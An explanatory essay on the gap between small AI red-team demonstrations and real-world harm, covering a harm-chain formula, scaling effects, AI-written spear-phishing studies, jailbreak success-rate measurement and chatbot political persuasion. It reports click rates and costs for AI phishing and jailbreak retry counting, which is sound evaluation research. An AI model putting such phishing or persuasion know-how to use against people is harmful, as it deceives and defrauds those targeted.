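# When small red-team demonstrations mispredict the real-world scale of AI harms

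## What a demonstration shows and what a harm forecast needs

A red-team demonstration is a deliberate, small-scale test showing that an AI system can produce a harmful output or effect. Testers might show that a chatbot can change voters' minds, or that it can write an email good enough to trick people out of their passwords. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry by the US standards agency NIST, describes the wider practice as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety tests before it releases a model, and that regulators have begun to rely on them. Readers of such a test usually want to know how much harm the system will do once the public and criminals have it, which the testers did not measure.

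Real-world harm can be far smaller or far larger than a test suggests. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot shifted people's views roughly ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in its arguments when the topic came up. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe how a model can give only safe answers in a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it is handling billions of requests.

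The persuasion result is a matter of external validity, which is how well a result found in one group and setting holds in another. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, break the question into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. A persuasion test can differ from real life on all four if it studies paid volunteers instead of voters, uses one long chat instead of months of passing remarks, measures a survey answer instead of a vote, and gives people a quiet task instead of a phone full of other things to read. The rare dangerous answer is a different problem. Even if the testers' requests matched the public's exactly, they could miss it because they sent too few.

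A result can hold in one place and fail in another, so a forecaster first specifies the target setting, meaning the people, attackers, defences and period the forecast covers. For example, the target might be email fraud against British pensioners over the next year, given the spam filters and bank checks they have now, rather than harm to "society". Fraudsters stole money by email long before chatbots existed, so the forecast should count only added harm, meaning harm beyond what would have happened without the AI system. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this marginal risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first use historical frequencies and case studies to work out the whole scenario for attackers who use little or no AI, and then ask what changes when the attackers have a model.

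### Possible, likely, large

People draw three conclusions from a red-team demonstration: that the harm is possible, that it is likely on any given attempt, and that it will be large in total. Each needs more evidence than the one before.

Testers can easily show that a model is capable of a harmful output by eliciting it and reproducing it. A clean test can't show that the model is incapable of it, as Kaur shows, because when a behaviour is rare, a model that can produce it passes nearly as often as one that cannot.

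For likelihood, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce the outcome they count as a success. Kaur argues that this rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to draw out the harm, how they score the outputs, what kind of attacker they have in mind and how they sample, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. In the simulations of *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), differently worded instructions also led automated red-teamers to produce different attacks and find different harms.

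Testers also tend to pick prompts because they are hard, which helps them find weaknesses but makes the results a poor guide to how often misbehaviour occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenAI's own set of difficult prompts could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. Where the real frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, predictions based on the prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, about the same as chance.

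Estimating total harm takes more than a trustworthy failure rate per attempt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest method, which is to multiply the number of queries by the failure rate per query. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries would then fail about 1,000 times in 100 million. This is a first approximation that treats every query as independent and assumes that nobody adapts. The result also depends on the testers' definition of failure, which may cover only harmful outputs or every answer that isn't a refusal, including gibberish. Even then, a failure is only a bad output, and it causes harm only if somebody sees it, acts on it and loses something as a result.

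### The harm chain

The harm chain follows those steps from attempt to loss:

> expected added harm = (attempts × share reached × effect per person reached × loss per success) − harm expected without the AI

The simplest way to count attempts is to count one per person the attackers target. The share reached, or reach, is the fraction of those people who encounter the content. The effect per person reached, or conditional effect, is the content's effect on someone who encounters it, such as the chance that they pay. Loss per success is the money lost or other damage done each time the attack works. Most demonstrations measure only the conditional effect, because the testers supply the attempts and show participants the content, and no one suffers a real loss.

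The published model most similar to the harm chain is that of Murray and colleagues, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. They count attackers and attempts separately because AI could give more people a reason to attack or let existing attackers work faster. The harm chain combines these two terms into total attempts and makes reach a separate term, because a scam or propaganda does nothing to people who never read it.

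An example with invented numbers shows how much the extra terms matter. Fifty volunteers read a scam email written by an AI system, and ten of them, or 20%, type payment details into a dummy website. A commentator reasons that criminals could send the email to a million people, that a fifth would pay, and that the average loss is $500, which makes $100 million. A forecaster fills in the whole chain for one country over one year:

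| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (people targeted) | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Share reached | 10% | 10% |
| Effect per person reached | 1% | 0.8% |
| Loss per success | $500 | $500 |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $240,000 |

The added harm is $260,000, and the commentator's figure is nearly 400 times as large. In this made-up country, filters stop most of the emails, most people who never agreed to take part in a study don't pay, and the gangs would have stolen almost half of the money anyway.

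Now suppose that AI makes the emails so cheap that the gangs target ten million people. The harm with AI rises tenfold, to $5 million, but the harm without it stays at $240,000, so the added harm rises about eighteenfold, to $4.76 million. The forecaster could not have known from the test on fifty volunteers whether to expect this.

The subtraction is easy to get wrong. A phishing test gives a raw success rate, so the forecaster has to subtract the harm that older methods would have caused. A persuasion experiment with a control group has already subtracted what people would have thought with no persuasive message. If campaigners would otherwise have sent a message written by a human, the fair comparison is with that message. The multiplication can also mislead, because it treats the links as unrelated averages. If the people most likely to fall for the email also have the most savings, the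 product of the averages is too low, and the forecaster can get a better estimate by running the chain separately for each group.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied their version of the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that AI raised the total risk in seven of the nine, and no single one of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every case. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions while the method is so new. I think the points on which their experts disagreed are more informative for anyone starting from a demonstration.

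Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change each factor in one of the scenarios. Their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities of success, partly because only the probabilities are capped at 1. Even so, the uncertainty was widest for factors that a red-team demonstration rarely measures.

### Why effects change with scale

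Economists met a similar problem with social programmes, which often do well in a trial and then disappoint when a government gives them to everyone. They call this voltage drop, meaning that the effect found in the research shrinks substantially at larger scale. In *What Can We Learn From Experiments?*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind imagine a researcher who has found an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and wonders whether to expect the same in a city, a state or a country. They sort the threats to scaling into statistical inference, properties of the population and properties of the situation.

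Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, turned this into a formal model. Without the costs, and in simpler notation, it comes down to two lines:

> measured effect = s₁T + x + e
>
> average effect at scale = s₂T

T is the part of the effect that everyone shares. The multiplier s represents the situation, with value s₁ in the small trial and s₂ when the whole population gets the programme. The term x is how far the trial participant's own response departs from the average, and e is the error in measuring it. The change on moving to scale is (s₂ − s₁)T − x − e, and a voltage drop means this change is negative.

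Statistical inference concerns the error, e. It may average out to zero across all studies, but a study picked for having the biggest effect tends to overestimate that effect. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In their model, the bias grows as more scientists compete. A red team that tries many prompts and publishes its most striking result runs the same risk.

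The population affects the result through x. People who expect to benefit are easier and cheaper to recruit, and journals favor large effects, so researchers have two reasons to study people who respond unusually well. For example, early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later one found no effect, probably because researchers had sought out adolescent women for the early studies.

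The situation, s, includes the quality of delivery, which the model assumes tends to fall as a programme grows. When California cut class sizes statewide, it had to hire less experienced teachers, and the gains were much smaller than in the earlier Tennessee trial. But s can also rise with scale. A mobile phone is worth more to its owner when more people have one, so a trial with a handful of phones would understate the benefit. Costs can fall through bulk buying or rise because good staff are hard to find. The full model has six sources of change, and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues stress that the sign of each is unknown in advance and that they may cancel out.

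The best-known measurement of the gap comes from nudges, which are small changes in how officials or firms present a choice. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials with 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that apply such methods for governments. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. Much of this sixfold difference probably reflects inflated published estimates rather than effects lost in scaling. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

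### When the programme is an attack

These findings apply only partly to fraud and manipulation. A government that rolls out a reading programme has to take the pupils it has, so personal differences average out and x disappears from the second line of the model. An attacker, however, can choose whom to target. Suppose a scam works on 50 people in 10,000. A programme evaluator would record an effect of half a percentage point and probably consider it too small to pursue, but a fraudster who can guess who the 50 are can profit by targeting them. For that fraudster, x stays in the sum with a positive sign, and a demonstration on ordinary volunteers would understate the effect per person reached.

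Attackers also drop what fails. A ministry may keep a disappointing programme going for years, but a gang that sends ten versions of a message can see which one brings in money and abandon the rest. The best version then matters more than the average of all ten, which a careful experimenter would report. Unlike teaching in California, the writing need not get worse as the operation grows, because a model can write another thousand emails without new staff.

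Other causes of voltage drop apply fully to attackers. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that experiments tend to produce unnaturally high compliance. For example, patients at home follow drug instructions much less well than closely supervised patients in a medical trial. A volunteer who has agreed to read an email resembles the supervised patient. Attackers also face opponents, such as a bank's fraud department, whose job is to stop them.

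There is therefore no standard discount to apply to red-team results. Dividing a result by six because nudge effects shrank by a factor of six would be a mistake, since most of that gap came from selective publication and nobody in the nudge trials was looking for the people on whom the method worked best.

### Which way each term pushes

Accounting for the number of attempts raises a harm forecast above the demonstration's result, because a test may have a few dozen attempts and a deployed system can have millions. Accounting for reach, the share of people who see the content, lowers the forecast, because the testers made sure that share was 100%. Subtracting the harm expected without the AI also lowers it, by a lot where criminals were already succeeding without help.

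A demonstration can overestimate or underestimate the effect per person reached. Attentive volunteers, a lucky small sample or a hand-picked best result will make the measured effect too high. It will be too low if real attackers target susceptible people, or if they can return to the same person repeatedly, which a one-off test does not allow.

A forecast can also overstate or understate the loss per success. It will overstate the loss if it assumes that every click empties a bank account, and it may understate the loss if it relies on averages from past frauds while AI lets attackers go after larger, richer and better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues call this change in victims "target uplift" and estimate it separately from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that each attack succeeds).

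## Check whether the demonstrated effect would survive a larger trial

When a forecaster scales a demonstration's per-person effect up to millions of people, any error in that effect is scaled up too. Two studies of AI-written spear phishing emails, which are tailored to each recipient, produced very different results. One study had 101 people and the other had more than 7,700, and both counted a click on the email's link as a success.

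### Two phishing studies

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers gave their university and field, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing. A random quarter, the control group, received ordinary spam that the researchers had reworded until it got past email filters. Another quarter received an email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers in general. The rest were split into two groups. For both, an automated tool searched the web for personal details about each volunteer, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email. In one of the two groups, the researchers could correct the emails before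 sending them.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of compulsory phishing training. A week before the first emails, the employees received a warning, training materials and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The researchers found public information about 4,010 employees and used small open models, which anyone can download and run, to write personalized emails to 3,310 of them. A security researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining employees got a generic email, either a password-reset notice based on an earlier training exercise or a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

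| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 101 volunteers expecting marketing emails | 7,741 staff expecting phishing |
| Clicks on generic emails | 12% | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) |
| Clicks on personal AI emails | 54%, or 56% with human help | 10.0% |
| Clicks on human experts' emails | 54% (one text for the group) | 24.2% (one text per person) |
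| Cost of each AI email | about 4 cents | under 3 cents |

Both AI methods were cheap to run. Heiding and colleagues' AI emails cost four cents each, excluding some $16,000 of labour to build the tool. Researching and writing a comparable email by hand took them about 34 minutes. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 emails, each of which took roughly 45 seconds of computing time.

The volunteers in the smaller study had given details that helped the tool find the right person and had agreed to receive emails, which probably raised the click rate. Inactive inboxes may have lowered it. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report that only 60 of the 101 volunteers claimed their reward within a week or clicked.

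Czybik and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they warned the staff, the university trains them regularly, and stronger models might write better emails. That is plausible for a similar workplace with no warning, but less certain elsewhere, since the emails had academic themes that suited a university. The researchers also put their server on the spam filter's list of approved senders, but this may have mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it. Neither team measured what an attacker could gain after a click.

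### How much 26 people can show

The 54% for fully automated emails comes from 14 clicks among 26 people. With so few people, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. A common way to work out how far is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In the treatment group, 14 of 26 people clicked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 71%. In the control group, three of 26 clicked, which gives an interval of 4% to 29%.

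The ratio of the two groups' click rates is even less certain. The rounded percentages give 54/12 = 4.5 and the raw counts give 4.7, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 14. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI emails drew more clicks than the spam, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how many times more.

The smaller study is also weak evidence that the AI matched the human experts. Thirteen of the 24 people in the experts' group clicked, almost the same share as in the AI group, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points in the humans' favour to 27 in the AI's. In the larger study, the human writer did much better than the AI, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. The two comparisons aren't quite the same, because Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one text for a whole group.

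These intervals account only for chance, so they show what might have happened with more volunteers of the same kind, not with warned employees. The larger study's 10% is far below the 35% to 71% range, so something other than sample size must explain most of the fall from 54%.

### Why 4.5 became 2.74

Czybik and colleagues report that personal emails drew 2.74 times as many clicks as generic ones. Since 2.74 is well inside the range from 1.5 to 14, chance could explain the whole gap between the two ratios. The studies also differed in ways that could have produced it:

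- Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading commercial model when Heiding and colleagues ran their test, and Czybik and colleagues used much smaller ones. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the small models did.
- Heiding and colleagues' tool started from each volunteer's university and field, while the larger study started from an email address alone. More information did not always help, though. The employees with the most detailed profiles clicked on 6.3% of the AI emails, about half the rate of the other employees who received them.
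- The generic emails were different. Heiding and colleagues had expected fewer than 5% of their control group to click. Had they been right, the same AI emails would have earned a ratio above 10.

The 2.74 ratio also combines human-written personal emails with the AI ones, and compares them with generic emails that went mostly to employees who had no public information online. Those employees may differ from their colleagues in many ways, including how they use email. The researchers made a fairer comparison possible by sending generic emails to a random 600 of the employees who did have public information. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 clicked (5.9%), compared with 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) for the AI emails. That gives a ratio of about 1.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.5.

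Ratios also make the two studies look more alike than they are. If a warning halves the clicks on every kind of email, the ratio stays the same while the number of victims halves. The harm chain depends on the difference between the click rates. For every 1,000 people reached, the AI emails drew about 420 more clicks than generic ones in the smaller study and about 45 more in the larger one. A forecaster who compared only the ratios, 4.5 and 2.74, would miss this ninefold gap.

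### The best of many small tests

The winner's curse arises because a striking result can owe as much to luck in who was tested as to the quality of the attack. That luck doesn't carry over when the same attack is tested again, so the result tends to shrink.

Suppose a red team writes 20 emails, tries each on 25 people, and reports the best one. If all 20 have a true click rate of 20%, a typical email gets five clicks, but the one with the most clicks gets about nine on average, or 36%. Anyone who tests that email again should expect 20%.

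In practice some emails really are better than others, and then only part of the winner's lead is luck. If the true rates and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best guess for an email's true rate is:

> average rate + [V / (V + N)] × (measured rate − average rate)

V is the variance of the true rates and N is the variance that chance adds. Suppose the true rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 25 people per email, chance adds a standard deviation of 8 points, so V / (V + N) is 25 / (25 + 64), or 0.28. The best of the 20 emails would have a measured rate of about 38% but a true rate of only about 25%. With 2,500 people per email, the best email's measured and true rates would both be about 29%.

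A gang that tried each version on thousands of people would find the 29% email and use it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many versions the testers tried and on how many people.

In the smaller phishing study, a formatting error affected 11 of the 24 emails from human experts. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, nearly double the rate among the other 13, of whom five clicked. Heiding and colleagues warn that the difference may be noise, so it doesn't establish that sloppy formatting makes an attack more successful.

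Requiring statistical significance makes the exaggeration worse when trials are small. With 26 people per group and three clicks in the control group, the other group needs at least nine clicks, three times as many, to pass the usual test. If the true ratio were 1.8, a trial with three control clicks could reach significance only by overstating that ratio. Heiding and colleagues reported all four of their groups, so there is no sign that they selected only the most striking result, but they chose their sample size on the assumption that the effect would be large.

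### When success rates measure different things

Chatbot tests often use different definitions of a successful attack, whereas two phishing tests can at least use the same definition of a click. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. Many published comparisons don't meet both conditions.

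The way testers count successes can alone greatly change the measured success rate. In one comparison, testers collected 392 responses to each request using a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and judged the most promising one, but they judged only a single response for an older jailbreak. The success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for the old one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

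Both counting rules are useful. The 98% rate roughly applies to an attacker who can retry at almost no cost and recognise a useful answer, while the 1% rate applies to a member of the public who asks once. It would be a mistake to multiply a rate based on hundreds of tries by the number of ordinary queries.

The choice of requests also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly lead a compliant model to break OpenAI's rules. A model that answers the other nine is counted as failing the test, even though it has done nothing dangerous.

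Finally, testers usually rely on an automated judge to decide whether each response is harmful, and judges make mistakes:

> measured rate = (share of harmful responses the judge catches × true rate) + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Two equally safe systems can appear to differ when a judge makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems truly fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The distortion can be much larger when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, a model that truly fails once in 1,000 requests will seem to fail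 about 20 times as often as it does.

The instructions testers receive also affect how often attacks succeed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports 22,500 simulated attacks by an AI attacker that followed 45 sets of instructions, rewritten from five real ones. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The researchers did not assign examples and definitions at random, so other features of the original instructions may explain part of these gaps.

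The experiment controlled which type of harm the instructions named, and switching it changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average. Switching the model under test changed them by a factor of about 1.31. A reader who sees only the final success rate could easily mistake a change in the instructions for a change in the model. These results come from AI attackers, and human red-teamers may respond to instructions differently.

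### Rated and actual persuasiveness

Persuasion researchers often ask people how convincing a message is, because this takes less work than measuring their views before and after. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such ratings may overestimate persuasive success, because people give the answer that seems socially desirable or are judging a hypothetical situation. For each study it covers, the meta-analysis uses the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour.

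People can also rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it. Someone who already supports a policy may give a speech in its favour full marks but have no room left to become more supportive, while an opponent may rate the same speech as weak and still soften a little. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which chatbots asked people to give to charity. Varying the chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust in it and the empathy they felt, but did not consistently change donations.

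This is enough to rule out using a rating as the effect per person reached, but not to determine how much to discount the rating. A demonstration that reports only ratings provides no estimate for that link of the harm chain.

### Compared with what?

To estimate added harm, a forecaster also needs a baseline of what people could do without the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that red-team reports rarely include this baseline. They recommend testing at least three groups on the same task: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

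> uplift ratio = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the AI didn't help. In the collected studies, mostly about planning biological attacks, the ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. Several studies were tiny, including one with four to six teams per condition. Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for one such planning task. The company's next system card reported a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on that type of task, which was not significant. Chance or differences between the trials could explain the drop.

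A non-significant result from so few people is not evidence of safety either. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift. They also want anyone who reports no meaningful uplift to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

A suitable baseline for AI persuasion is a person with a reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment that used this baseline. The AI was more persuasive overall, but its effect declined as participants answered more questions, while the humans' effect held steady. A shorter experiment might have shown a bigger lead for the AI.

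For phishing, the baseline depends on what the attacker would otherwise have sent. The 1.8 ratio is a reasonable starting point for a spammer who now sends everyone the same text. A criminal who already writes each email by hand would see the click rate fall from 24% to 10% after switching to the AI in the larger study. But that study's human writer needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which drew 24 clicks. In the same time, the AI could write about 930 emails on one graphics processor, which would draw about 93 clicks at the 10% rate. For this criminal, all of the added harm would come from sending more emails.

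## Estimate how many people persuasive content would reach

The phishing researchers reached people by getting their emails past spam filters. Reaching people with political persuasion is harder because they also have to pay attention and, if the persuader is a chatbot, they have to take part in the conversation.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message, by coming across it and giving it some attention, before accepting or rejecting it. In the harm chain, receiving the message corresponds to reach, and accepting it corresponds to the conditional effect.

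Paid survey experiments measure only the second step. Researchers usually recruit people through Prolific, a website where members take part in studies for money, and then show them the message. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, nobody could leave the page for the first 30 seconds, and the researchers told people who watched a video to pay careful attention. Many teams also exclude anyone who fails an attention check.

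### Effects on people who take part

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points further than a control group who had no such conversation. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

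Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests they found the conversation interesting enough to continue, but they might not have started it outside a paid study.

Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. After about six minutes, the chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect"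 but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. The comparison is loose because other researchers had measured the adverts' effects earlier, on different participants.

Chatbots can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on issues ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Talking with a persuasive chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with talking with one about a neutral topic.

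The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had. Forecasters should therefore consider who is reached when they combine reach with the conditional effect. Sympathisers are probably the easiest people to draw into a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. That can help a campaign collect signatures, but one trying to change minds may mostly reach people who already agree.

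In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An election forecaster therefore needs to estimate the effect on polling day, which could be far smaller than the effect measured at the end of the chat.

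Typical conversations in the three sets of experiments led by Hackenburg lasted 7 to 14 minutes. All three papers warn that it may be hard to get people to talk politics with an AI for that long without paying them.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Political campaigns already have ways of persuading people, so Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos. Their two experiments had 10,417 participants in total.

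In the first, 5,150 people either discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video about it, or watched an unrelated video. The policy at issue would let undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. To give both methods a good chance, the researchers chose a video of a teacher that had worked well in an earlier study and based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for persuasive conversations.

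The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 for the chatbot and 0.20 for the video. Half of the people assigned to a chatbot got one that claimed to be human, which made no detectable difference.

A three-minute video is much longer than a normal campaign advert, so the second experiment used real adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covered three issues and had 5,267 participants. The results below are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the side being argued for, measured immediately afterwards.

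| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advert |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| No rise in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the adverts won over almost exactly the same share of people. On the full five-point scale, the adverts did slightly better. A campaign would therefore have gained nothing per person by replacing a short video with a conversation, even if everyone had been willing to talk to the chatbot.

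### Getting people to open the chat

Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people outside a survey. In February 2025 they bought adverts on Meta inviting people to talk with a chatbot. The adverts cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. They drew 650 clicks but only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything, or about one for every 264 accounts reached.

The following month, the researchers offered a $1 gift card. The advert was seen by 8,253 people and 248 took the survey, but 59% of those who took it typed nothing to the chatbot, so they saw only its greeting, which contained no argument. Another 29 typed one message, and 73 typed at least two.

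To see what this could mean nationally, Chen and colleagues applied the response rate to 130 million American adults, about half the total:

> 130,000,000 × (73 ÷ 8,253) × 5% ≈ 57,000 votes

The 5% is roughly how much the first experiment's conversations had raised support five weeks later, averaged over three questions about immigrants and college costs. Chen and colleagues call each additional supporter of a policy a vote, but that person may not vote differently or vote at all.

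Applying the 5% to all 130 million adults would give 6.5 million votes, more than 100 times as many, entirely because it assumes the content reaches every adult.

Sampling error alone gives the 57,000 a 95% interval of about 46,000 to 72,000, calculated in the same way as for the phishing clicks. Other uncertainties matter more. A university placed the adverts, and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organisations, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the total may be an upper bound. Advertising platforms also tend to target the people most likely to respond, and a campaign aimed at half the country would soon run out of them. Without the gift card, the response rate from the first trial would give about 25,000 votes, even if a single typed message counted as a conversation.

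Prolific was the cheapest source of conversations, at $2.39 each, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Persuading 5% of them would produce 5,500 votes.

### The cost of each vote

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote and adverts $100. The calculation is simple:

> cost per vote = cost per person exposed ÷ (measured effect × discount factor)

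In the unpaid Meta trial, each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about $0.05 in model use. Dividing the $3.68 total by the 5% effect gives $74. The same calculation gives $53 for the trial with gift cards and $48 for Prolific. The discount factor is the fraction of the measured effect expected to remain in the target setting. All three figures set it at 100%, which assumes that people recruited through adverts would respond exactly like the survey participants.

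For the adverts, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per 1,000 showings, or five cents each, and a discount factor of 1%. Five cents divided by 1% of 5% is $100.

The 1% comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals. Chen and colleagues asked them how much of a video's effect in an experiment would remain a day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advert. Answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They acknowledge that keeping 100% of the experimental effect for chatbots may overstate what chatbots can do.

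The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* raises the same issue. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) covers that version and gives costs of $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. It also gives the first experiment's size as 5,150. The 2025 version says 5,198 in one place, but its group sizes add up to 5,150.

The ranking reverses if both methods have the same discount factor:

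| Share of measured effect that remains | Advert, cost per vote | Chatbot, cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

Chen and colleagues compare the adverts' cost in the bottom row with the chatbots' cost in the top row. Within any row, the two methods have the same effect per person, but a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as showing an advert.

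However, one good reason to discount chatbots less than adverts is that Chen and colleagues counted a conversation only if the person typed something. A campaign pays for an advert whether or not the viewer watches it, so the discount for adverts has to cover everyone who wasn't paying attention. The $3.68 already includes the cost of showing the invitation to thousands of people who ignored it, so a large discount for inattention would count those people twice.

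Still, 100% is probably too high. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The typical survey participant also typed four messages, whereas the $53 figure includes people who typed only one. Counting only conversations with at least two messages raises that figure to about $73.

If adverts keep 1% of their measured effect, chatbots are cheaper per vote only if they keep more than 48% to 74% of theirs, depending on how the campaign recruits people. That is possible, but 11 of the 12 experts estimated that adverts keep more than 1%. If adverts keep even 2.1%, they cost less per vote than the cheapest chatbot in the study would at full effect. In Google's own data, adverts cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings, which would lower their cost per vote to between $5 and $16 even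 if they kept only 1% of their effect.

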